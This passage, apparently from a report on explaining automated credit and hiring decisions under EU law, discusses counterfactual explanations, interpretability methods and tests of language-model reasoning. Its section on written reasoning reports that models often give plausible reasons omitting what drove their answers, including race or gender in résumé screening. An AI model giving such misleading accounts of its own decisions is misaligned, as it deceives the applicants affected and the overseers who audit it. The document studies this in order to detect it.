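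Both sides are more confident about the loss of accuracy from using simpler models than the evidence justifies. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, linear regression performed about as well as a random forest, a much more complex model, on the diabetes data, and both had similarly low error on the breast cancer data. These are small medical datasets, and the experiments were about explanations, so they show that the loss can be negligible but not that it usually is. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, and reports the same from personal experience. That suggests the loss is often acceptable in credit, but banks might also choose simple models because their staff and supervisors prefer them. Neither source provides a current estimate of the loss for credit scoring.

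A lender can measure what it would lose by using an interpretable model instead of a complex one. It trains both on the same past loans, tests them on later loans that neither has seen, and compares the results in money and in wrong refusals. Suppose the complex model avoids 20 more defaults per 10,000 loans, and each default costs €1,500. The simpler model then costs the lender €3 more per loan, which might be less than it would spend on checking attributions and answering complaints. The lender should also consider the effect on applicants, because a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid.

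The GDPR does not require any of this. The Court did not forbid complex models, and Metikoš can only hope that courts will read a preference for interpretable models into Article 86 of the AI Act. But a lender that keeps a black-box model has chosen one that is harder to explain correctly, so it should at least be able to show an authority how much accuracy it gained.

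## Checking a statement of what would have changed the result

The reruns that check an attribution can also serve as counterfactual explanations. If the model approves the loan when the missed payment is removed, the lender can tell the applicant so, without choosing a reference person or dividing up points. The Court of Justice came closest to recommending a method in paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the source of criterion 4, so lenders have good reason to prefer counterfactual explanations.

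Criterion 4 is easy to test, because a rerun either gives the stated result or it doesn't. Choosing among the many true statements is harder, because some are much more useful to the applicant than others.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the smallest change to a person's data that gives the wanted result, with every other input held constant. To find it, an engineer leaves the trained model as it is and searches for altered inputs x′ that make this total as small as possible:

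λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's result for x′, y′ is the desired result, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired result, and the second penalises large changes. The engineer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the result is close enough to y′. Searches that start from different random points can end at different answers, so the lender may have several explanations to choose from.

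Euros and yes-or-no facts need a common scale before anyone can compare changes in them. Wachter and colleagues suggested

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| / MAD of the input

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values and the median value. Measured relative to the MAD, a €400 change in income counts for much less when incomes vary widely than when most applicants earn about the same. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to state in a sentence.

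They used a small neural network to show how much the choice of distance affects the result. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they searched for changes that would have produced an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search mostly changed the earlier grade average, which has a narrow scale, and returned impossible values such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD distance, it kept that average the same and changed the exam score. It also changed the race of the two Black students to white, which revealed that the model's predictions depended on race.

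Later methods add conditions to the search. Some consider only changes a person could make, which rules out a different age, and others require the altered data to resemble a real person's (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, 2026). Some methods return several different changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers approaches that balance variety against closeness to the original data and against the risk that a change stops working when the lender retrains the model.

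### Three true answers to one refusal

For the applicant with 32 points, reruns of the example model give these results.

| What changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 54 | Approval |
| 12 months at the address | 48 | Refusal |
| 12 months at the address and an income of €2,000 | 50 | Approval |
| An income of €3,600 | 50 | Approval |

Three of these changes reverse the decision, and the lender could truthfully send any of them. An applicant who reads only the first will blame their payment record, while one who reads only the third will think they applied a few months too early and earn slightly too little. The last misleadingly suggests that they earn far too little, when the model approves everyone earning €1,800 who has not missed a payment.

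A lender that wants few complaints would probably send the statement about income, which gives the applicant little to dispute. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that partial disclosure gives the decision-maker a new kind of power. Their example is a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to itself, without mentioning that other rates exist.

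Always sending the closest change is not an entirely neutral rule, because which change is closest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues' distance doesn't work in the example. Nine in ten applicants have M = 0, so the median and the MAD are both 0 and the formula divides by zero. The same happens with A. In such cases, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation, another measure of spread. With the shares of applicants assumed earlier, the standard deviation is 0.3 for M and 0.4 for A, so removing the missed payment is a distance of 1/0.3 = 3.33 and settling the address is a distance of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The distance for income depends on how much income varies among the lender's applicants.

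| MAD of applicants' incomes | No missed payment | 12 months and €2,000 | €3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | **3.33** | 3.50 | 9.00 |
| €400 | 3.33 | **3.00** | 4.50 |
| €900 | 3.33 | 2.72 | **2.00** |

Each of the three statements is the closest in one of the rows, although the model and the applicant are the same in every row. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about two lenders. One lender's data equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, while the other's equate it with $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for the applicant to earn the money or stay in the job.

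### What people can change, and what changes with it

Many people will read a counterfactual explanation as advice, which researchers call recourse. Much of the criticism of counterfactuals is about whether this advice works.

Barocas and colleagues object first that a change in an input is not an action. Nobody can undo a missed payment, but it stops counting after 24 months. If the applicant missed it 15 months ago, the payment and the move will both have stopped counting in nine months, and the applicant will score 58 on the same income just by waiting, which none of the three statements mentions.

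Actions also tend to change several inputs together. Suppose an applicant with an income of €1,900, a missed payment and a settled address scores 49. The lender truthfully writes that an income of €2,000 would have been enough. The applicant finds a job at €2,300 in another city, moves there, applies again and scores 40 + 23 − 10 − 4 − 12 = 37. Their income rose by more than was needed, but they ended up with a lower score because the lender had not told them that a move would count against them. Barocas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can mislead by leaving out what a person must not change.

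Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats inputs as independent. They replied that an important use of counterfactuals is helping people find errors in their data, and that it is very hard to accurately model how a person's circumstances affect one another. The reply is strong when someone is contesting a decision. If the credit bureau confused the applicant with a namesake, correcting the record changes nothing else about them, and 54 is the score they should have had. The reply is much weaker for advice, because changing one circumstance can change others, as in the case of the applicant who moved.

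Contesting is also the main purpose of the right to an explanation, and paragraph 62 concerns what "would have led" to a different result in the past. So the lender owes the applicant a true account of the decision, not a plan for the next application. Methods that consider only changes a person can make give better advice, but as Barocas and colleagues point out, they can hide that a decision depended on something like race, which may be what the person needs to know to contest it.

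A lender that does want to give advice can use methods that model the effects of actions. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares three approaches. An ordinary counterfactual is the smallest change to the data that would lead the model to approve the person. Causal recourse is the least demanding action that would probably lead to approval, taking the action's side effects into account. Improvement-focused recourse is the least demanding action that would probably make the person a good borrower, whether or not the model would approve them. The last two need at least a diagram of what causes what, and few lenders are likely to have a reliable one.

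### Whether the change still works after retraining

Lenders retrain their models, so a person who follows a suggestion for a year may then be assessed by a different model. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often this matters. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, including HELOC, which has 8,291 home equity lending records. They generated counterfactuals with several methods, then tested the same counterfactuals on 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had slightly different parameters, some were retrained on resampled data, and some had a different number of units.

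On HELOC, nearly all the changes found with Wachter and colleagues' method worked on the original network, but on average only 52% still worked on the altered versions.

The altered networks differed little from the originals. Retraining on resampled data had the largest effect, changing about 5% of predictions across the four datasets. But the smallest change that reverses a decision puts a person only just past the threshold, where a small shift in the model can reverse the decision again. Suppose retraining raises the example model's deduction for a missed payment from 10 points to 11. An applicant with an income of €3,600, or with €2,000 and a settled address, then scores 49 and is refused. The applicant without a missed payment still scores 54 and is approved.

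Methods designed to survive retraining did much better, but usually by requiring larger changes. On HELOC, three of them kept between 98% and 100% of their counterfactuals valid, with changes two to three times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. A fourth kept 95% valid with smaller changes, but only 59% on a breast cancer dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba also found that guarantees against small parameter changes were little indication of whether counterfactuals would survive retraining. A lender therefore needs to test a method on the kind of model update it makes itself rather than rely on a published score.

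Larger changes are not equally hard for everyone. Across 36 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that recourse more likely to survive retraining generally went with a wider gap between groups in the burden it placed on them. Their explanation is that the safest recommendations lie where successful past applicants are most common, which usually means copying the majority. They would rather have the lender share the work. When it updates its model, it could train several equally accurate candidates and deploy the one that honours most of its earlier advice. If a piece of advice has a chance p of surviving one randomly chosen new model, the chance that at least one of k candidates honours it is

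1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5 and three candidates, the formula gives 87.5%. But it covers one person at a time, and a lender deploys one model for everybody. Ganesh and colleagues could not always find a model consistent with all the advice in their experiments.

Advice can also stop working because many people follow it. König and colleagues give the example of job applicants who learn that an employer's model favors activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If many of them use tools that generate such activity automatically, it no longer indicates skill, and the next model gives it no weight. Refused borrowers could similarly keep an old address on paper. In König and colleagues' analysis, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often failed in this way, while improvement-focused recourse remained valid in a wide range of cases. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*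 (2024) adds that advice can stop being valid even if the lender never changes its model, because trends such as inflation alter people's circumstances.

Missing data is a simpler source of failure. Lenders sometimes have to fill in a missing value with an estimate, and a counterfactual based on a wrong estimate may not work for the real person. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that, with one input missing, the median validity of the recommended changes was 71% for ordinary methods and 86% for robust ones.

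This makes "we will approve your loan" a risky statement, but it doesn't make "we would have approved your loan" false. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that binds the lender even after it changes its model. The GDPR contains no such rule. A lender can stay in the past tense and warn that its model may change, or it can commit to honouring the statement until a given date. It should avoid wording that sounds like a commitment if it has not made one.

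### What paragraph 62 settles

Under paragraph 62, a national court could find information about variations "sufficiently transparent and intelligible". The Court of Justice's press release likewise presents such information as a way to meet "the requirements of transparency and intelligibility". These requirements concern form, but paragraph 58 also requires relevant information about the procedure and principles applied. On this reading, the Court held that a counterfactual can be clear enough but did not decide whether it provides all the required information.

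Others read the paragraph more generously. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, reads the Court as identifying the counterfactual method as a possible way to explain the output of complex algorithms, then examines whether the method is adequate. CDBF, a Swiss site on banking law, considers it a good method to tell people how variations would have changed the result, and cites Wachter and colleagues in support.

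The article by Wachter and colleagues is awkward to cite for this purpose. They wrote that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved" and meant this as an advantage, but the Court has since recognised a right to information about that logic.

A second lender might use the same model but also refuse everyone who earns less than €1,800. All three statements would be true at both lenders, because the applicant earns exactly €1,800. Someone who earns €1,500, moved recently and has no missed payment would score 51 points and get a loan from the first lender, but the second would refuse them. The second lender would also have checked the applicant's income against its minimum, so that check would be part of the procedure it actually applied, but none of the three statements mentions it.

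Still, a counterfactual fits in a sentence, contains no mathematics, and works for a model of any size. An examiner with access to the system can also confirm the causal link it states in one rerun. But a single counterfactual does not show people how the controller weighted their data, which Advocate General Richard de la Tour also asked for in his Opinion to the Court of Justice.

#### Factors that did not reverse the result

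The most serious omissions are inputs that lowered the score but did not decide the outcome alone. A lender that sends only the missed-payment statement leaves out the move, although settling the address would have added 16 points. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their counterfactuals for white law students left race unchanged even though the model used race, so an input's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that it was irrelevant.

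US credit law instead requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, Barocas and colleagues explain. Lenders may not omit any principal reason, though in practice they give no more than four. A lender can find these reasons by comparing the applicant with people who scored just above the pass mark. This comparison identifies the applicant's largest weaknesses, whereas a counterfactual identifies the smallest change that would have led to approval. The disclosed reasons are often vague, however. For example, a lender may cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short.

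The wording of paragraph 62 offers a way to combine the two. It refers to a different "result", and the judgment's example of a result is a credit profile, not a refusal. A change from 32 points to 48 is then a different result even though the lender still refuses. The paragraph also refers to "the personal data taken into account", without limiting this to the items that could have reversed the decision. Langenbucher and Bauer seem to read it similarly, since they write of changes to the score as well as the decision. A lender that follows this reading can report the effect of the address and has little excuse for leaving it out.

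### A rule for choosing and reporting a set

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out that people who hear "raise your savings to €14,000" assume that €15,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold when they are two years older. With a complex model, both assumptions may be false. They also prove that a counterfactual is uninformative about the model, in the technical sense they defined in earlier work, if it fails as soon as the data around it change slightly and the change it describes also fails for people very similar to the applicant.

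Their remedy is for the provider to state the limits. In one example, based on German credit data, the applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks or more would be enough, but only if they do not open a checking account, a condition few people would have guessed.

The following rule puts these points together. No court has prescribed it.

1. Before seeing any results, the lender fixes which values it will try for each input, how many inputs it will change at once, and how it will choose among the answers.
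2. It reruns the whole system as it stood on the day of the decision, including the cut-off and any policy rules.
3. It lists every change that reverses the decision and would no longer do so if any part were left out. The list includes changes the person cannot make.
4. For the notice, it chooses the fewest statements that together mention every input on the list. If that is still too many, it starts with the inputs that move the score most when changed alone, and says that others exist.
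5. It adds any input that moved the score substantially but is not on the list.
6. With each statement, it gives the range in which the statement holds, what must stay the same, and whether the lender will honour it later.
7. It adds a sentence on how the system combines the data.

The evidence file keeps the full list, the settings and the reruns, so an examiner can see which statements the lender left out. For a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs, trying every change of up to three inputs takes 4,525 reruns, which a computer can easily do. Notices must be much shorter, and Barocas and colleagues note that a large enough set of explanations would eventually reveal the model.

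For the applicant, the list in step 3 contains the three changes that led to approval. Two of them cover all the inputs, so the income-only statement stays in the file. The lender could write:

"You scored 32 points and needed 50. With no missed payment on record, you would have scored 54 and we would have approved the loan. Having 12 months at your address would have raised your score only to 48, but 12 months there and an income of €2,000 would together have been enough."

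The first statement holds for any income of €1,400 or more, and the second stops holding if the applicant moves again and earns less than €3,600. The set passes criterion 4 because each rerun gives the stated score, and it lists all the data the model used, as criterion 2 requires. The applicant still cannot tell from it why the missed payment mattered so much. To explain that, the lender needs step 7, which could add a sentence such as "we deduct points for a missed payment and for a recent move, and deduct more when an applicant has both". An engineer can get that sentence from the example model's formula, but with a large neural network, someone first has to find out how the model combines the two facts.

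## Checking explanations drawn from inside the model

In the example model, an engineer can see how the missed payment and the recent move combine by looking at the hidden unit, h. For the applicant with 32 points, h is 1 and the model multiplies it by −12, so "Hidden unit h was active and lowered the score by 12" describes that step exactly. The engineer can confirm this by forcing h to 0 while leaving the applicant's data unchanged, which researchers call an intervention. The score then rises to 44. No change in the applicant's data could have the same effect, because h is 1 for anyone with a missed payment and a recent move.

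The applicant can't use a sentence about h, so the engineer translates it by running all four combinations of M and A, and finds that h is 1 only when M and A are both 1. The lender can then give an explanation that the applicant can check against their own records: "We deduct points for a missed payment and for a recent move, and 12 more when an applicant has both."

Nothing in the formula supports calling the unit "financial instability", which is a claim about the applicant's life. An experienced loan officer might well use those words, and instability may even be why the combination predicts default. But h is 1 for someone who moved for a better job and forgot a phone bill, and 0 for someone who has lost their job and pays every bill from savings.

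The lender would need evidence from outside the model to justify the label. Assume again that both facts apply to 2 in 100 applicants, so h is active for 20 people in 1,000. Suppose bank statements show that 100 of the 1,000 were overdrawn for most of the year, including 12 of the 20. The label would be wrong for 8 of the 20 people given it, and the unit would miss 88 of the 100 people in difficulty. A notice that used the label would fail criterion 1 (a true account of the procedure). It would also encourage applicants to argue about their character when they should be checking the credit bureau's record.

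### Finding parts that can be named

Hidden units in real networks are rarely as tidy as h. A common hypothesis, described by Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and each unit helps represent many of them. Engineers therefore look for patterns across the activations, the numbers that the units pass on.

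A probe is a simple classifier that an engineer trains on a model's activations. The engineer runs the model on, say, 10,000 applications, saves the activations of one layer, and trains the probe to predict a known fact from them, such as whether the applicant rents their home. If the probe predicts well on new applications, the activations contain that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that research on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in activations.

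Suppose 18 of the 20 applicants with h = 1 in the example model rent their homes. A probe that predicts "rents" whenever h is 1 would be right in 90% of those cases. Yet the model receives no information about housing and deducts nothing for renting. To show that a model uses a piece of information, an engineer has to change that information inside the network and see whether the result changes.

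Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Its encoder turns an activation into a code, and its decoder reconstructs the activation from that code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that use many entries at once, so each activation becomes a combination of a few entries, which researchers call features. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, but Šekrst and Geld point out that features nobody can read would meet the training objective equally well.

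A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, writing down what they have in common, and testing whether the label predicts where else the feature is active. This test cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that merely accompanies it, so a label that scores well can fail when the data change. For example, the label "financial instability" might predict a feature's activity among one bank's customers but not among another's.

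Experts mislabel features even when the task is arithmetic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model adds two-digit numbers, a task that let them check each feature against all 10,000 possible sums. They found they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from examples alone. For instance, they thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Labels for features involved in a credit decision will be harder to check, because nobody can list every possible application.

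### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features does not show how one led to another. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude, built a method for drawing those connections for a single input:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to imitate the output of the model's blocks of hidden units, using only a few features at a time.
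2. They put it in place of those blocks, which gives a "replacement model".
3. For the input they want to explain, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words each word draws on. The output for this input now matches the original exactly.
4. They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later one it affects. The arrow's strength is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.
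5. They prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the features and costs about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. They intervene in the original model to test the steps that the graph suggests.

In the example model, the arrow from h to the score has a strength of 1 × (−12) = −12. The missed payment and the move also have direct arrows to the score, with strengths of −10 and −4 respectively.

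The best-known test comes from the companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the graph, because a wrong graph would have been unlikely to predict it.

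Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They switched off one feature in the original model, measured the effect on another, and compared this with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Interventions in the replacement model and the original model had reasonably similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

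### Activations described in plain language

Attribution graphs take experts a long time to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a method that produces English sentences instead. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second copy predicts the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. Before that, both copies are trained on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions in readable English.

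The descriptions can be useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another test, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished poem. They reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, then used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time.

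But a description does not have to be true to be rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The descriptions were more reliable on general themes than on details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The team uses the method mainly to generate hypotheses, which it then tests by other means.

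Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, just as "the house with the red door" identifies a house without indicating who lives there. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a supporting experiment in which descriptions from a similar method identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

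*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a language model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. A lender could ask the oracle whether an applicant's file made the decision model represent the applicant as foreign. A "no" would be weak evidence, because oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports.

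### What the percentages measure

Developers of autoencoders and transcoders report how closely these tools reproduce a model's activations or layer outputs. These figures seem suited to an acceptance test.

| Work | Model | Variation missed | Another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Small 18-layer language model | 11.5% | The replacement model predicts the same next word in 50% of selected cases |
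| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | In the companion paper, replacing Texas with California changes the answer |
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models | 20–30% | Completeness score of 0.95 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | 20–40% | Editing a description changes the rhyme about half the time |

The 50% figure covers only cases in which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy predictions do not inflate it. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts of a graph comes from named features rather than unexplained errors. The 0.95 in *CLT-Forge* is higher than the 0.80 that Ameisen and colleagues give for one representative graph, but it comes from much smaller models.

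None of these figures is the share of decisions that a method explains correctly. The example model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an engineer builds a replacement for it without a hidden unit and chooses the fixed deductions that fit the lender's applicants best. With the shares of applicants assumed earlier, these are 12.4 points for a missed payment and 5.2 for a move. The two facts produce a variance of 20.24 in the score, of which 2.07 comes from the hidden unit's extra effect, so the replacement misses

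2.07 / 20.24 ≈ 10%

of the variation. That is a better figure than any in the table. Yet the replacement gives the applicant about 41 points instead of 32, and no part of it responds to the combination. The average hides this because so few applicants have both facts. An intervention reveals it at once. The replacement predicts that removing the missed payment adds 12.4 points, when it really adds 22.

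*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes reconstruction, how well a substitute imitates each layer's output, from replacement, how well the whole substitute behaves like the original. It argues that changes to the substitute should have the same effects as changes to the original. The lender needs evidence of replacement in the applicant's own case. Barez and colleagues note that the field's standards are still evolving, so a lender cannot yet cite a recognised pass mark.

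### Where an internal account can fall short of the legal standard

Even a well-tested internal explanation can fail the criteria derived from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in six ways, some of which are easier to repair than others.

**Its terms are not the person's data.** Criterion 2 requires that the applicant can tell which of their data the system used, and h is not an item of data. The best reply is that the engineer can trace h back to the missed payment and the move, and forward to the score, so the notice can describe those inputs and the score. Paragraph 42 of the judgment leaves room for this, since the Court of Justice of the EU held that "logic" can cover a wide range of logics. Attribution graphs of language models also start from the words of the input, so an engineer can often trace a feature back to a line in the application. If the engineer can't trace a feature back to the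 applicant's data, it should stay out of the notice.

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues cover only part of a model's computation and don't explain why attention went where it did. For example, when they asked a model what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph traced the answer (B) to a feature for words that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features. If a lender's model refused someone because a feature for "long credit history" did not switch on, that feature would be missing from the graph.

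A partial account can still be true and pass criterion 1, but the lender has to know whether the part it found was enough to change the decision. A reasonable pass condition is that removing all the paths the lender names would reverse the decision. Switching off h recovers 12 of the applicant's 26 lost points and leaves a score of 44, which is still a refusal, so an account that names only h fails. Switching off the two direct deductions as well gives 58 and an approval, so an account that names all three paths passes.

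**The explanation describes a replacement model.** A transcoder can imitate the original model by other means. Given the pairs "Zagreb: Croatia" and "Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them all into the first layer. If the original model works through the chain, the merged graph is shorter but less faithful. Šekrst and Geld accept that intervening in the original model, as the researchers did with Texas, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the features that the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder.

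Most credit models can be tested without a replacement model, because an engineer can intervene directly in a network with a few hundred hidden units. The problem is more serious for lenders that use large language models, and some of these lenders can't run the tests at all. Anthropic has released tools for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But a lender that rents a closed model over the internet usually sees only the text it produces and would depend on the provider for evidence from inside the model.

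**The graph is too long for the notice.** Paragraph 59 rules out a detailed description of every step, and a pruned graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Pruning harder makes the graph less complete. When Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph for one prompt from 236 nodes to 27, its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.58. But paragraph 59's limit applies only to the notice, which needs just one or two sentences that the engineer has confirmed by intervention. The graph can go into the evidence file, since applicants don't need to read it.

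**An explanation drawn from inside the model leaves out what lies outside the network.** No analysis of h would reveal the cut-off of 50 or a rule against third loans. If the model is a language model, its written instructions are also part of the procedure and can change the outcome as much as the application does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that, to comply with the law, operators of AI systems that act in several steps will probably need a record of the inputs, the tools used, who approved what and the outcome, more than a transcript of the model's reasoning. The lender can fill this gap with ordinary record-keeping.

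**An internal explanation gives causes but not grounds.** It shows what lowered the applicant's score, but not why that justified a refusal, which is what Górski wants a lender to show. The reply is that describing the procedure "actually applied" means describing causes. Knowing those causes also lets the applicant check whether the lender's stated grounds had anything to do with the refusal.

### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

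A language model can generate plain-language reasons along with a decision. These reasons might pass criterion 5 (concise and intelligible) without editing, but whether they pass criterion 3 (why this result) depends on whether they led to the decision.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The models acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

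Later findings are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others, but also work showing that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports research from this year in which models had settled on an answer long before they stopped writing, so the rest of the written reasoning did not produce the answer. The same paper notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. For example, multiplying two long numbers is hard without the intermediate steps, so those steps probably contribute to the result.

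This is a problem for credit and hiring, where a model can accept or reject an application without writing anything down and can produce a plausible reason for either decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) suggest that this is why written reasoning is so uninformative in résumé screening. They examined cases in which a candidate's apparent race or gender affected the decisions of several leading models. Neither keyword searches nor a review by another model found any explanation that mentioned either trait. They also examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, on the 63 résumés for which changing the apparent race or gender reversed the decision, and it never mentioned either trait.

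A lender can test written reasoning without looking inside the model by changing the fact that the reasoning cites and running the application again. Language models may answer differently each time, so the lender has to run both versions repeatedly. Suppose the model rejects the application in 92 of 100 runs and usually cites the missed payment. If it still rejects the application in 90 of 100 runs after the lender removes the missed payment, the reasoning gives a false account of what drove the refusal, even if it sounds sensible.

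The other test is to alter the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning and checks whether they affect what follows. If someone changes "has missed a payment" to "has never missed a payment" in the reasoning and the model still reaches the same decision, the decision probably did not depend on that sentence. Until the reasoning has passed such tests, the lender can use it to draft the notice but should not treat it as evidence that the notice is accurate.

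### Evidence that a protected trait affected the result

Internal methods can add most to an evidence file where the written reasons leave something out. Much of the research is about hiring, and recital 71 of the GDPR names e-recruiting without human intervention alongside online credit refusals. Article 22(4) forbids automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Sex is not on that list, but equality law covers it.

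An audit normally starts with pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of the trait being tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to compare how often Black and white candidates received a positive answer. The method establishes a causal effect directly, without access to the model's internals, but the result may hold only under the conditions tested.

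Karvonen and Marks tested models on real résumés from applicants for IT jobs, with the names changed. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the gap in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking three leading models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10%. An employer that tested the simple prompt but used a more realistic one could therefore have missed the bias in its own hiring.

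They then looked inside four open models. They took a separate set of invented texts that differed in race or gender, and calculated the average activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, in the space of possible activations. For any activation v, the intervention is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Applying it throughout the network reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and typically to under 1.

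That is better evidence than a probe could give, because changing the information changed the decisions. The models also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Comparing pairs of résumés cannot show whether race explains this gap, because a college can also signal prestige or region. Neutralising the direction removed most of the gap, even though the direction came from texts unrelated to these colleges, which suggests that race played a part. Karvonen and Marks concede that they cannot definitively isolate race as the cause. The intervention also had side effects, including a 3.7-point drop in one model's score on a general knowledge test.

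These models are now well over a year old, but studies from 2026 still find that demographic traits affect hiring decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. It traces part of this to alignment, the training meant to make models behave well, which shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found an internal direction for expertise that changed hiring decisions when the researchers strengthened or weakened it. It also found that tests of behaviour often underestimate the distinctions that models encode. A model can encode a distinction without using it in a given decision, so this finding justifies further testing but does not prove discrimination.

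For a single applicant, the lender can combine both kinds of test. Suppose it runs the applicant's file through the model 200 times with their own name and 200 times with a name that suggests a different ethnic origin. The model refuses the application 130 times with the first name and 96 times with the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. After the engineer neutralises the direction for ethnic origin, the model refuses it 112 times with the first name and 110 times with the second. The evidence file should record the prompts, the model version, both sets of runs, how the engineer found the direction, and what else changed when they neutralised it.

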